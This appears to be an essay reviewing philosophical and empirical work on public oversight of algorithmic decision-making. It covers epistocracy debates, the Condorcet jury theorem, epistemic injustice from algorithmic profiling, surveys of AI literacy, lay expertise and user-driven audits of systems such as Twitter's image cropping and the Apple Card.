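The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if experts were also better at judging the values, that would not give them the right to decide. He breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: that political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of the answers than others, and that knowing more justifies power over those who know less. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A nutritionist may know what someone should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force the diet on him.

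Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. This answers the nutritionist example well, but it doesn't show that experts should have power. Even if claimants know too little to set a fraud model's threshold, the ministry may not be fit to set it either. Brennan admits that his principle leaves open who should have power, or whether anyone should. The principle also has most force against people who want power over others, so it applies more strongly to a voter who demands a stricter threshold for claimants than to a claimant who asks why staff refused her own request.

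Estlund's other objection is that reasonable people will never agree on where competence begins, and he holds that any way of distributing power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. A voter exam would fail someone who knows nothing about the candidates but rightly trusts her well-informed sister, even though she may be voting sensibly. The people who pass may also share prejudices or blind spots that nobody has noticed. Estlund doesn't need to prove that they do, only that a reasonable person could worry about it.

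The worry is reasonable in technology. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, the philosopher Ting-an Lin (2024) recalls that Apple launched a "comprehensive" health-tracking app that could not track menstrual cycles. Apple's engineers were competent, but Lin thinks that including more women in the design work would probably have exposed the omission before the launch.

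Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and concedes that restricted voting may violate it, but he argues that universal suffrage is even more unjust. Even if he is right about elections, there are other ways to oversee an algorithm. A government can commission an expert audit without disenfranchising anyone, and it can let claimants question the auditors without asking them to do the statistics.

One can also accept that voters have a duty to be competent but hold that the duty is light. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, a reply to Brennan, places much of the burden on political parties. If the parties offer sound programmes, voters can easily choose competently among them. Citizens could presumably choose just as easily between two thresholds that a trustworthy regulator had checked, though they would need some way to tell whether the regulator deserved their trust.

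### Can a crowd know more than its members?

Some democrats meet the competence argument head on and claim that a large group can be wise even if its members are not. They appeal to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right and a wrong answer. Each of them is right 55 percent of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin, and their errors are independent of one another. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

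$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\, 0.45^{101-k} \approx 0.84$$

With 11 voters the figure would be only 63 percent, and with 1,001 it would be over 99.9 percent, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a larger group, leaving the voters' slight tendency to be right.

The theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

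Shared misinformation does damage even when voters are right more often than not, and consulting more people helps little if they have all read the same story. Suppose that on half of all questions a misleading news story reaches everyone and cuts each voter's chance of being right to 45 percent, while on the other half each voter has a 65 percent chance. The average is 55 percent. A majority of about 100 voters would be right on only about 16 percent of the questions with a misleading story and nearly all of the others, or 58 percent overall. A million voters would do worse, at 50 percent, because the majority would almost always be wrong when the story misled them.

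A related idea, the "miracle of aggregation", has the same weakness. If 9,000 of 10,000 voters choose at random, they split roughly evenly, and the 1,000 who know something decide the result. But ignorant people rarely choose at random. If 60 percent of the 9,000 vote on the same false rumour about benefit fraud, they outnumber the other ignorant voters by 1,800, so the 1,000 informed voters lose even if they all agree. Brennan says most democratic theorists no longer think such models apply to real democracies, and he seems right to set them aside.

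Independence is a problem for experts as well. If ten auditors all rely on figures from the ministry that runs the model, a mistake in the figures will mislead all ten. Their agreement is then little better evidence than one auditor's opinion. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, and it is unclear whether "are 13 wrongly flagged people too many?" has one in the required sense.

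Miller and Pinto give a better argument for including many people, which is that outsiders think of things insiders have missed. This works only if people tell one another what they know. A ballot records how a claimant votes on the threshold, but not what she knows about the form.

### Reasons that do not depend on better decisions

All these arguments treat public involvement as a way to get better decisions, so they would no longer justify it if someone found a more effective way. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) look for reasons to involve the public that would still hold in that case. They give two arguments based on how people in a society ought to relate to one another.

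Wielinga and Buijsman begin with research on courts and other authorities. People are more satisfied with a decision when they think the procedure was fair, even if they lose. They care about "voice", the chance to be heard, and "benevolence", the decision-maker's evident willingness to consider their needs. Being treated this way also shows people that they have standing in their community, which supports their self-respect. Since algorithmic systems now help make many decisions, Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that the people affected need a regular way to be heard when an institution develops and uses such a system, and that the institution must take them seriously.

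Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it fairer, although many understood the explanation. Letting the group discuss and change the division did have that effect, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. This fits the idea that people value having a say, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was already the best. The experiment also measured only whether people felt fairly treated, and a ministry could produce that feeling by holding a pleasant meeting that had no effect on its decisions. The point about self-respect is harder to dismiss, because people who learn that the meeting was a sham have good reason to feel insulted.

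Wielinga and Buijsman's other argument comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In Young's account, people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable influence in return. They are oppressed when institutions prevent them from developing their abilities or from expressing their experience where others will listen. Wielinga and Buijsman observe that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduce algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. The people these systems check for compliance with benefit rules then have no say in the terms. If an elected government had ordered the system, its voters would have had some influence, but a minority whom nobody listened to could still be oppressed.

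*The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) uses Young's ideas to explain why a fair-looking output is not enough. People need money, schooling and confidence before they can apply for a job or a loan, so an algorithm that treats all applicants evenly may be fair only to those who got that far. A system can also give people something they want while putting them in a category that misrepresents them and that they cannot control.

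This argument partly answers Himmelreich, who thinks further democratisation is redundant where elected bodies already govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text has not decided whether companies may replace their translators with AI. But every law leaves some choices open, and people cannot hold a new democratic process for each one. Wielinga and Buijsman would require one only where a system has a dominating influence on people's lives, and they concede that Young's definition does not settle how strong that influence has to be.

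They are less convincing on whether participation reduces injustice. Himmelreich doubts that it does. They reply that a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence. They agree with him that majority voting alone will not protect minorities. They also take seriously the danger that participation exploits the people it is meant to help, and suggest paying participants and focusing on control over systems rather than helping to design them, which takes more work.

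The relational arguments change what citizens need to know. If a claimant deserves a hearing because the ministry has power over her, she deserves it even if she knows nothing about statistics, just as a defendant need not study law before addressing the court. The hearing doesn't entitle her to the final say, and Brennan still has a point about that. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a fair procedure can matter more than the best outcome, but an honest claimant might disagree if she lost her rent money because a well-run public meeting chose the worse threshold.

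### What democratising AI would change

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four goals that people have in mind when they call for the democratisation of AI: wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, a wider distribution of its profits, and public control over how society governs it. These goals can conflict, because a public with control over governance might decide to restrict access. Seger and colleagues think public control should take priority when that happens.

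Lin asks how far use, development and governance would each reduce algorithmic injustice. Lin defines this as a structural problem in which AI helps impose undeserved burdens on some groups and gives unearned advantages to others, often without anyone intending it. Wider use can help people who lack access to care. For example, Google's software for detecting a diabetic eye disease has reached patients in India, where eye doctors are scarce. But wider use can also spread harm, as when many American hospitals used an algorithm that gave Black patients less care than they needed.

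Letting more people develop technology has similar limits. Companies can publish their models for others to build on, but if everyone builds on the same few models, their systems will share the same flaws. If one system wrongly rejects someone, the others may too. Lin sees more promise in letting affected people help decide what to build and whose interests count, provided that companies give them real influence.

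Public control over AI is the kind of democratisation closest to oversight, and Lin has doubts about each way of achieving it. Legislators often lack expertise, and research on American politics suggests that they respond more to industry and the rich than to the middle and working classes. Broad direct participation may end in majority rule, which can silence the people with the most to complain about. Lin is more hopeful about citizens' juries and similar groups chosen at random, but asks who would choose their questions and whether governments and companies would follow advice they disliked.

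None of this leads Lin to reject democratisation. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, also warn against dismissing it too early and identify eight sceptical arguments they consider plausible but mistaken. Lin worries that the word "democratisation" can make a practice sound better than it is, and calls this "democracy washing". If DWP gave every claimant a free chatbot to help with the form, it could say it had democratised AI, but claimants would still have no say over the threshold.

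## Noticing and naming harm done by an algorithm

People must notice that a fraud model's threshold causes harm before they can ask for a say in how it is set. An honest claimant whose advance arrives a day late has little reason to suspect a model, and she can't tell whether the same thing is happening to anyone else. Milano and Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that this kind of isolation can leave people without the shared concepts they need to understand what is being done to them.

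### How individual results hide a pattern

Milano and Prunkl, who are philosophers, write about algorithmic profiling, in which software draws conclusions about a person from personal data. Websites use it to choose the adverts, posts and search results that each visitor sees. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Profiling gives each person an individual result.
2. People cannot see one another's results, or the personal details that led to them.
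3. People develop concepts for a shared harm, and learn to apply them, largely by comparing experiences.
4. Profiling therefore makes it harder to recognise and name the harms it causes.
5. Those harms fall mostly on groups that already suffer other injustices, so these groups lose the most.

Milano and Prunkl call the condition in step 2 "epistemic fragmentation". It affects people watching recommended videos on YouTube because no viewer knows what the site recommends to the others, whereas people in a seminar room all hear the same talk and can see who else is there.

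Suppose two neighbours, a woman and a man with similar qualifications, are looking for work. An advertising system shows her reception jobs and shows him management jobs that pay twice as much. She may conclude that the area has few good jobs or that her CV is weak, and neither conclusion would lead her to complain. He has no reason to think anyone has favoured him. If they compare phones, they will see that the adverts differ but not why, since he may have searched for management jobs. They would need to hear from many other men and women before they could reasonably suspect that sex affected which jobs they were shown.

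Milano and Prunkl accept that the woman probably knows what sex discrimination is, but they count her inability to apply the concept to her own case as a hermeneutical injustice too. An explanation can even make things worse. If an employer's software rejects her and the employer blames a missing qualification, she may be satisfied with that reason, although a statistical analysis would show that the requirement mostly screens out women.

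Other harms may have no name yet. Milano and Prunkl point out that Facebook's news feed groups users by machine-generated similarities, many of which match no familiar social category. If a system treated people badly because they scrolled late at night, its victims would have no word for what they had in common and no obvious way to find one another.

People have often discovered harms by talking to one another. The women at Cornell who coined "sexual harassment" did so after finding that their stories matched. In Flint, Michigan, after the city switched its water supply to a polluted river, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Because they shared a supply, they could compare experiences with their neighbours and see that something was wrong, but this did not make officials believe them. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024)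 recounts that the authorities repeatedly dismissed the complaints until academic investigators found high levels of lead.

Targeting also hides adverts from people who might have complained on a victim's behalf. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, note that complaints about adverts have mostly come from concerned third parties. A financial adviser might report an advert for a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report a fashion advert that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. They could do this because everyone who read the same newspaper saw the same adverts. Online, the adviser may never see the adverts aimed at people in debt. If a car company shows a sexist advert only to people who share the stereotype, perhaps nobody will object.

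Fragmentation makes harms harder to notice, but not impossible. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that the internet has also made it much easier for people to find others like them. Stewart, Cichocki and McLeod (2022), in *A Perfect Storm for Epistemic Injustice*, argue that social media algorithms sort people into groups that share little information, but they grant that movements such as Black Lives Matter have relied on the same platforms to organise. Benefit claimants can compare their experiences in an online forum, but only if they suspect there is a reason to.

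### When officials will not use the concept

Members of a dominant group sometimes refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalised people have developed from their own experience, such as a name for a harm. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls this "willful hermeneutical ignorance" in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012).

Kristie Dotson used this idea to define "contributory injustice". As Clanchy (2026) explains in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, the victim of a contributory injustice understands her situation well because her group has good concepts for it. She cannot make a more powerful person understand it, at least partly because he refuses to learn those concepts or to use them as her group does.

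Claimants in a forum might notice that their payments often stall after they move house, and start calling this "the moving penalty". When one of them uses the phrase to an official, he might understand only that she has moved. If he has never heard of the idea because claimants have no say in how the ministry describes its work, she suffers a hermeneutical injustice. If welfare advisers have explained it to him several times and he still insists on calling it a routine check, the injustice is contributory.

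In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) replies that her original account already covered groups who understand their experience but cannot get it across. Her example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White people asked whether to "accept" or "reject" them, but they saw themselves as British citizens whom nobody was in a position to accept or reject. Fricker agrees that a hearer who resists a concept out of self-interest is to blame for doing so, though not for the whole injustice, which she still regards as structural.

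This dispute is partly about labels, but it affects which remedy will work. An official who merely lacks a concept can learn it from a leaflet, but one who refuses to learn it will need an order from his manager or a court. Kay and colleagues similarly warn that inviting marginalised people to take part in development at AI companies may achieve nothing if the developers are wilfully ignorant.

Clanchy would sometimes remove the need to be understood. A claimant needs the official to understand her situation only because he withholds money she needs until she explains it. Clanchy calls this "hermeneutical gatekeeping" and suggests either persuading institutions to stop it or finding other ways to get people what they need. If the ministry paid advances at once and checked claims later, a claimant could pay her rent whether or not an official understood her. This would help whether the official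 was ignorant or stubborn, though it might also let through more fraud. It would do less for public oversight, because the ministry would not learn about the moving penalty from claimants who no longer had to explain it.

### Insulting outputs and generated answers

Some harms are obvious without any comparison. In 2015 a user of Google Photos found that the app had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) discusses this as a representational harm, in which a system reinforces a group's subordinate position, and contrasts it with an allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or an opportunity. An example of allocative harm is a woman getting a lower credit limit than her husband despite their shared finances. A couple can discover this by comparing their limits, but few strangers make that comparison.

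Edenberg and Wood argue that many representational harms are epistemic injustices because they strengthen the prejudices through which people interpret the world, such as assumptions about who looks like an expert or a criminal. This extends the idea well beyond cases where people lack the concepts to name a harm, since the man with the photographs already had a word for racism. Milano and Prunkl's argument applies better to subtler cases. For example, translation software has turned "she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" after translating it into a language without gendered pronouns and back. A single user could easily mistake this for an isolated error, and would see the pattern only after looking at many translations.

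Kay and colleagues extend the idea of epistemic injustice to generative AI, which produces text and images rather than sorting people. They describe four kinds of injustice. A model may repeat prejudices from its training data, people may use it deliberately to discredit a group, it may misrepresent experiences it does not understand, and it may give some groups worse information than others.

Their example of misrepresentation is a slideshow of imaginary group selfies from different historical periods, made with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans, feudal Japanese warriors and Aztecs all smile broadly at the camera like modern Americans. A single picture would mean little, but a blogger who saw them together recognised that an American way of smiling had been imposed on other cultures.

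As an example of unequal access to information, Kay and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its average figure for a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Its figures for Israeli strikes were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. The model is obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. But somebody who reads only Turkish could not have discovered the discrepancy, and people still mostly use chatbots alone and in one language.

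### What researchers have measured

Most arguments in this literature rest on examples. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an empirical test, and treats advertising as a way of distributing concepts. A group can receive too little of a useful message, or so much of a narrow or sensational one that it distorts their understanding.

The researchers looked for both problems in surveys from 1986 and 1987 that evaluated advertising about AIDS. They used such old surveys because they had no comparable data on online advertising. Heterosexual respondents reported seeing less of the campaign than homosexual respondents did. People who had seen it were more likely to report moderate or no change in their behaviour than substantial change. Respondents who strongly agreed that newspapers had been too sensational worried less about AIDS. The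 researchers note that these are only correlations, and that people who were already unworried may have been quicker to find the coverage sensational.

They also propose a fairness condition for showing an advert to two groups, $a$ and $b$. It requires that $R_a = R_b$, where for either group $g$

$$R_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} s_i u_i}{\sum_{i \in g} u_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if person $i$ sees the advert and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is the probability that $i$ would understand it. Roughly, the platform must reach the same share of the people in each group who would understand the advert. Suppose each group has 100 members, and each member has a 40 percent chance of understanding the advert in group $a$ and a 70 percent chance in group $b$. A platform that shows it to half of each group meets the condition, because $R_a$ and $R_b$ both equal 0.5. Yet on average only 20 people in group $a$ will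 see and understand the advert, compared with 35 in group $b$. The researchers include a separate cost for people who see an advert and don't understand it, and a platform would need that cost to detect the problem.

None of this shows whether seeing other people's results helps anyone recognise a harm. Researchers could test this more directly by giving some jobseekers only their own adverts and others their own alongside those of strangers, then asking both groups what they thought was happening.

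### Missing facts or missing concepts?

A sceptic could say that the woman next door lacks a fact rather than a concept. If someone told her that women were seeing worse jobs than equally qualified men, she would call it discrimination at once. Fricker's 2016 paper supports this objection, since she insists there that hermeneutical injustice requires a shortage of shared concepts. British films about the Second World War left out Black soldiers, and many white Britons forgot that Black soldiers had fought. Fricker says that this ignorance involved only a failure of belief and evidence, not a missing concept.

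The objection seems right about the job adverts, and it is right about the American hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care as a measure of ill health, although Black patients had used less care than equally ill white patients. The patients did not know that an algorithm was assessing them, and knowing this would have helped them more than a new word. Both cases fit better under distributive epistemic injustice, an unfair distribution of information. Milano and Prunkl can keep their label if it covers every failure to apply a concept, but that makes it very broad. They even include girls who know that Instagram pictures are posed and filtered but feel inadequate anyway.

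The objection is weaker against harms that nobody has named, because people have to see several similar cases before they can name what the cases share. People who lack information about those cases can therefore end up without a concept for the harm. Milano and Prunkl admit that such gaps are often clear only in retrospect, which makes this part of their argument plausible but hard to test.

Another problem is that fragmentation isolates rich and poor alike, whereas Fricker's account requires that some groups have less than a fair chance to shape shared concepts. Step 5 of the argument shows that some groups are harmed more than others, but not that they are more excluded from shaping those concepts. Milano and Prunkl's case is stronger for content moderation, where platforms use rigid categories to decide what counts as harmful and the users most affected have no say in those categories.

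### Can outsiders make the comparison?

Perhaps journalists and researchers can make the comparisons for ordinary people. Milano and Prunkl's own examples suggest this. Scientists found that setting a user's gender to "female" in Google's advertising settings led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Other scientists found the problem with the hospital algorithm during routine statistical checks on a hospital's data. A statistician with thousands of records can measure a disparity better than two neighbours can.

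But researchers need access, and companies can obstruct it. The Markup, an investigative newsroom, planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a special browser that recorded what platforms showed them. According to Milano and colleagues, Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds.

Researchers also have to know what to look for. The British advertising regulator has used software that poses as a child to see which adverts children receive. This is a sensible way to catch gambling adverts aimed at children, but it will not reveal a harm to a group that nobody has thought to imitate. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) warns that researchers may also fail to consider or validate terms a community has already developed for itself. So outsiders are probably the best people to measure a harm that already has a name, but they will often need the people affected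 to tell them about a new one.

### What pooling experience would take

Pooling experiences can reliably reveal unequal treatment only if enough people contribute. Suppose a system shows a well-paid job to half of all men and 30 percent of women. If ten men and ten women compare screens, five men and three women might have seen it. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time even if the system treated the sexes identically. With 100 of each, a gap at least as large as 50 to 30 would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries. Contributors would also have to record their sex and qualifications, and the group would have to be varied, since women comparing screens only with other women could not discover the difference.

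Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2021) describe how broadcasters asked their audiences to send in targeted adverts from social media, which helped campaigners and academics find misleading ones. Regulators could make this easier by requiring a public, searchable archive of adverts that records which groups received them, or regular statistics on how a system's results differ between groups. They could also limit targeting, so that more people see the same things. Both approaches have drawbacks. An archive detailed enough to reveal discrimination might expose individuals, and some people value anonymity because they would face stigma if others knew what they were looking at.

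Data alone would mostly supply missing facts. To form new concepts, people also need somewhere to talk about what the data leave out, as the women at Cornell had. Kay and colleagues suggest that chatbots could help isolated people find similar stories, with the consent of those who told them, but don't regard this as a substitute for meeting and organising. The people who run the system would then have to respond to what emerged. If claimants established that the moving penalty was real, DWP would need to start recording house moves as a reason for delay, or explain publicly why not.

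## What lay people know about algorithms, and how unequally

Claimants who compare notes about late payments will suspect a model only if one of them has heard that ministries use them, and few people in Britain have. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents carried out with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, found that 93 percent had heard of driverless cars and 90 percent of facial recognition in policing. Only 24 percent had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and 18 percent of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. Lenders and ministries were already using these last two kinds of AI, while driverless cars were not yet part of everyday life in Britain.

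### Who has heard of AI

Almost everyone is aware of AI in general. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97 percent of adults knew of it. Use was less even. In the previous three months, 59 percent of all adults had used generative AI, but only 8 percent of those aged 85 or over had.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in the United States in February 2026 how much they had heard about AI, and 48 percent answered "a lot". That share was 61 percent among people under 30 and 36 percent among those 65 and over. It was 60 percent among people with upper incomes and 44 percent among those with lower incomes. Among men it was 55 percent, and among women 41 percent. A fifth of people with lower incomes had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of people with upper incomes.

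Americans have learned about AI quickly, but mostly about chatbots. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), which covers the same survey, puts the share who had heard a lot about AI at 26 percent in 2022. It also reports that chatbots were the first technology that came to mind for 29 percent of people when they thought of AI, followed by robots and science fiction at 8 percent. No answer given by at least 3 percent of people was about systems that score or select people. Somebody could use ChatGPT every day and still never wonder whether a model was used to assess her benefit claim.

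Researchers found unequal awareness of algorithms before chatbots became popular. In *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (2021), Anne-Britt Gran and colleagues surveyed 1,624 people in Norway, where almost everyone was online, and 61 percent reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Awareness was higher among younger and better-educated people. Kelley Cotter and Bianca Reisdorf found a similar pattern among American search engine users in *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (2020). People who searched more often and for more purposes also knew more about how search engines choose results, which suggests that people learn about algorithms partly by using them. The public can't learn about a fraud-detection model this way, which makes the model harder to oversee.

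### Why confidence is a poor guide to knowledge

Most of these figures are self-reported. YouGov (2026) instead tested Americans in April 2026, and 34 percent correctly identified what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the technology behind chatbots). Among daily AI users, the figure was only 41 percent.

Researchers use the term "AI literacy" for the ability to understand, use and judge AI. They can measure it with self-ratings or tests, but the results of the two methods are only weakly related. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which a total of 2,765 people both rated themselves and took a test. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme and tested German-speaking adults, so the result might be peculiar to that programme's questionnaire.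 But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave different questions to 288 Taiwanese teachers and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6 percent of the variation in test scores.

Imprecise measurement weakens correlations, but not enough to explain one this low. If the questionnaire and the test each had a respectable reliability of 0.8, correcting for their imprecision would raise the correlation only from 0.055 to about 0.07.

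Self-ratings and test scores differ partly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues asked teachers whether they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." One of their test questions asked which classroom task called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. A teacher who uses a chatbot comfortably every day could honestly rate herself as skilled without ever having used that setting. People also need some knowledge of a subject to notice what they don't know about it, so beginners may be poor judges of their own ignorance. Zhang and colleagues found 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but had lower test scores, and 59 who rated themselves low but scored close to the average.

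Mistaken confidence matters because it affects who speaks. In Pew's survey, 22 percent of men and 15 percent of women were very or extremely confident in using chatbots. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, so the men did not necessarily know more. If only people who felt qualified spoke at a public meeting, men could speak more than women without being better informed.

Tests may examine the wrong knowledge. Zhang and colleagues object that some existing tests include technical terms, such as "tokenization", that teachers don't need. The tests and questionnaires that Verí reviews mostly assess people as users of AI, measuring whether they can apply it, check its answers and avoid relying on it too much. A claimant who failed every question about chatbots could still ask "three times what?" Nobody seems to have measured how many people can ask questions like that.

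### What farmers and patients knew

Surveys of this kind test lay people for expert knowledge and find that they have less of it than experts do. They cannot show what lay people know that experts don't. Sociologists have looked for that knowledge in case studies, most famously in one of sheep farmers.

In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there in June and expected to lift the ban after three weeks. Its scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where grass keeps absorbing caesium and passing it to the sheep. The government extended the ban indefinitely, and a few farms remained restricted until 2012.

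The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with the scientists in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). The farmers knew how hill farming worked, though not the chemistry of caesium. Officials suggested keeping lambs on the less contaminated valley grass, but there was too little of it and the farmers needed it later in the year. An adviser proposed feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said their sheep would not eat. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

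Many farmers also suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists assured them that the caesium had come from Chernobyl. Researchers who later measured it attributed only about half to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, though they suspected Sellafield more because of its history of secrecy than because of any measurement.

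The AIDS activists who changed how the American regulator tested drugs knew how patients behaved in clinical trials, and medical researchers needed that knowledge. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes drug trials in the 1980s that gave some patients a placebo and barred participants from taking other medicines. These rules were meant to produce clean data, but desperate patients broke them. Some had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting the real drug, and some shared pills with other participants. Activists argued that trials should admit more typical patients and let them take other treatments, since people would then have less reason to cheat and the results would apply to more patients. Several government statisticians agreed, partly because their profession had long debated the same question.

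The activists had to teach themselves virology, immunology and trial design to be heard. They were not right about everything. They had pressed for faster drug approvals, and some later worried that drugs were being approved too fast for anyone to tell which ones worked.

### Experience and expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans warn against the idea, encouraged by these two cases, that ordinary people generally have expertise that scientists overlook. They accept that the Cumbrian farmers were experts on sheep and hill grazing, but through long practice that most people have never had. The farmers' success is a reason to listen to experts without credentials, not to give the general public a say in questions such as how caesium moves through soil. Nor does experience alone make someone an expert, since a person can spend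 thousands of mornings lying in bed without acquiring any expertise.

Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise: "contributory" expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and "interactional" expertise, the ability to talk about it competently with those who do. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in farming but could not talk to radiation scientists in the scientists' terms. Collins and Evans point out that the farmers shouldn't have needed to, since the scientists could have learned enough about farming to understand them. The AIDS activists did have to learn the scientists' language.

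Benefit claimants hold both well-founded and doubtful beliefs, and the distinction helps to sort them. A claimant who has filled in the form a dozen times probably knows which question misleads people. If her payments stalled twice after she moved house, her belief that the model penalises moving is only a good hypothesis, because she can't see what happened to people who moved and were paid on time. Collins and Evans would want someone with the records to test it. They would also give every citizen a say in the political part of the decision, such as how many honest claimants may have their payments delayed.

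Wynne replied that this division comes too late, because somebody has already decided what the technical question is. The ministry may ask how well its model finds fraud, while claimants want to know why honest people in urgent need have to wait. An expert can answer the ministry's question correctly without addressing the claimants' question. Wynne's objection seems right, but it is a stronger argument for giving claimants a role in choosing the questions than for trusting their answers.

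*Epistemic-Democratic Tension in The Bottom-Up Governance of Algorithms* (Cotter, 2024) applies the idea of lay expertise to the algorithms that platforms use to select and rank what people see. Cotter argues that people learn about these algorithms from experience, including from how an algorithm makes them feel, and that much of this knowledge is tacit. Researchers, journalists and policymakers see a system from fewer angles, so they miss problems. Algorithms also affect groups differently and often harm marginalised groups most. Cotter concludes that governing algorithms well requires lay experts. She proposes that governments and companies accept ordinary people as authorities on what algorithms mean to them, and specifically seek out the expertise of marginalised groups.

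Cotter argues against the assumption that people who lack technical vocabulary have nothing to contribute. She is persuasive, since a video creator may understand very well that a platform rewards outrage without knowing how it calculates a ranking. But the creator's authority on what an algorithm means to her does not extend to what it does. She knows that her audience halved in March, and she may believe that the platform demoted her for being gay. This may be true, but her audience could also have fallen because a rival started a similar channel. Cotter leaves open how to combine the participation of affected people with decisions based on expertise, a question Collins and Evans would want answered.

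### What users find when they test a system

Users sometimes test a system themselves. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied four cases in which people used Twitter to expose what they saw as bias. They collected 17,984 relevant tweets, sorted 1,800 of them by hand and trained software to sort the rest.

The largest case began in September 2020, when a white PhD student posted a photo of himself with a Black colleague and noticed that Twitter's preview kept showing only his own face. Thousands of people joined in, many by posting tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The preview seemed to show McConnell whichever end he was at.

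Li and colleagues found five kinds of tweets: those that proposed explanations, supplied evidence, spread the news, put the problem in a wider context, or mainly expressed outrage. Outrage made up 69 percent of the tweets about Twitter's previews, whereas 85 percent of those about the Apple Card, a credit card, spread news or drew in other people. Explanations never made up more than 6 percent of the tweets in any case. The typical participant posted only once, but Li and colleagues think the large number of posts attracted journalists and put pressure on the companies.

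Users were good at noticing that something looked wrong but much less able to establish what it was. In the Twitter case, some participants pointed out that the algorithm might be responding to contrast, a smile or glasses, and suggested lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's. One wrote a program to run the tests systematically. But repeatedly posting photographs of the same two politicians shows only how the algorithm treats those photographs. Twitter's researchers later compared many faces and found that the algorithm favoured white people over Black people, by about 4 percentage points from an even split. Reliably detecting a bias of that size takes around 1,200 different pairs of photographs, which few users would have had the patience or skill to assemble.

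The Apple Card case was harder because users could not run experiments. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other people, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, then told similar stories. New York's financial regulator investigated, found no illegal discrimination, and blamed the trouble on a badly managed launch. Some critics thought its audit was too weak to settle the matter.

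True stories can mislead people about whether an algorithm is biased. Suppose a lender ignores sex completely, but for other reasons gives spouses very different credit limits in 10,000 of 100,000 couples. The husband will have the higher limit in about 5,000 of those couples and the wife in the other 5,000. A famous post accusing the lender of sexism will mostly attract replies from the first group. Those replies will all be accurate, but only someone with the lender's records can count the other couples.

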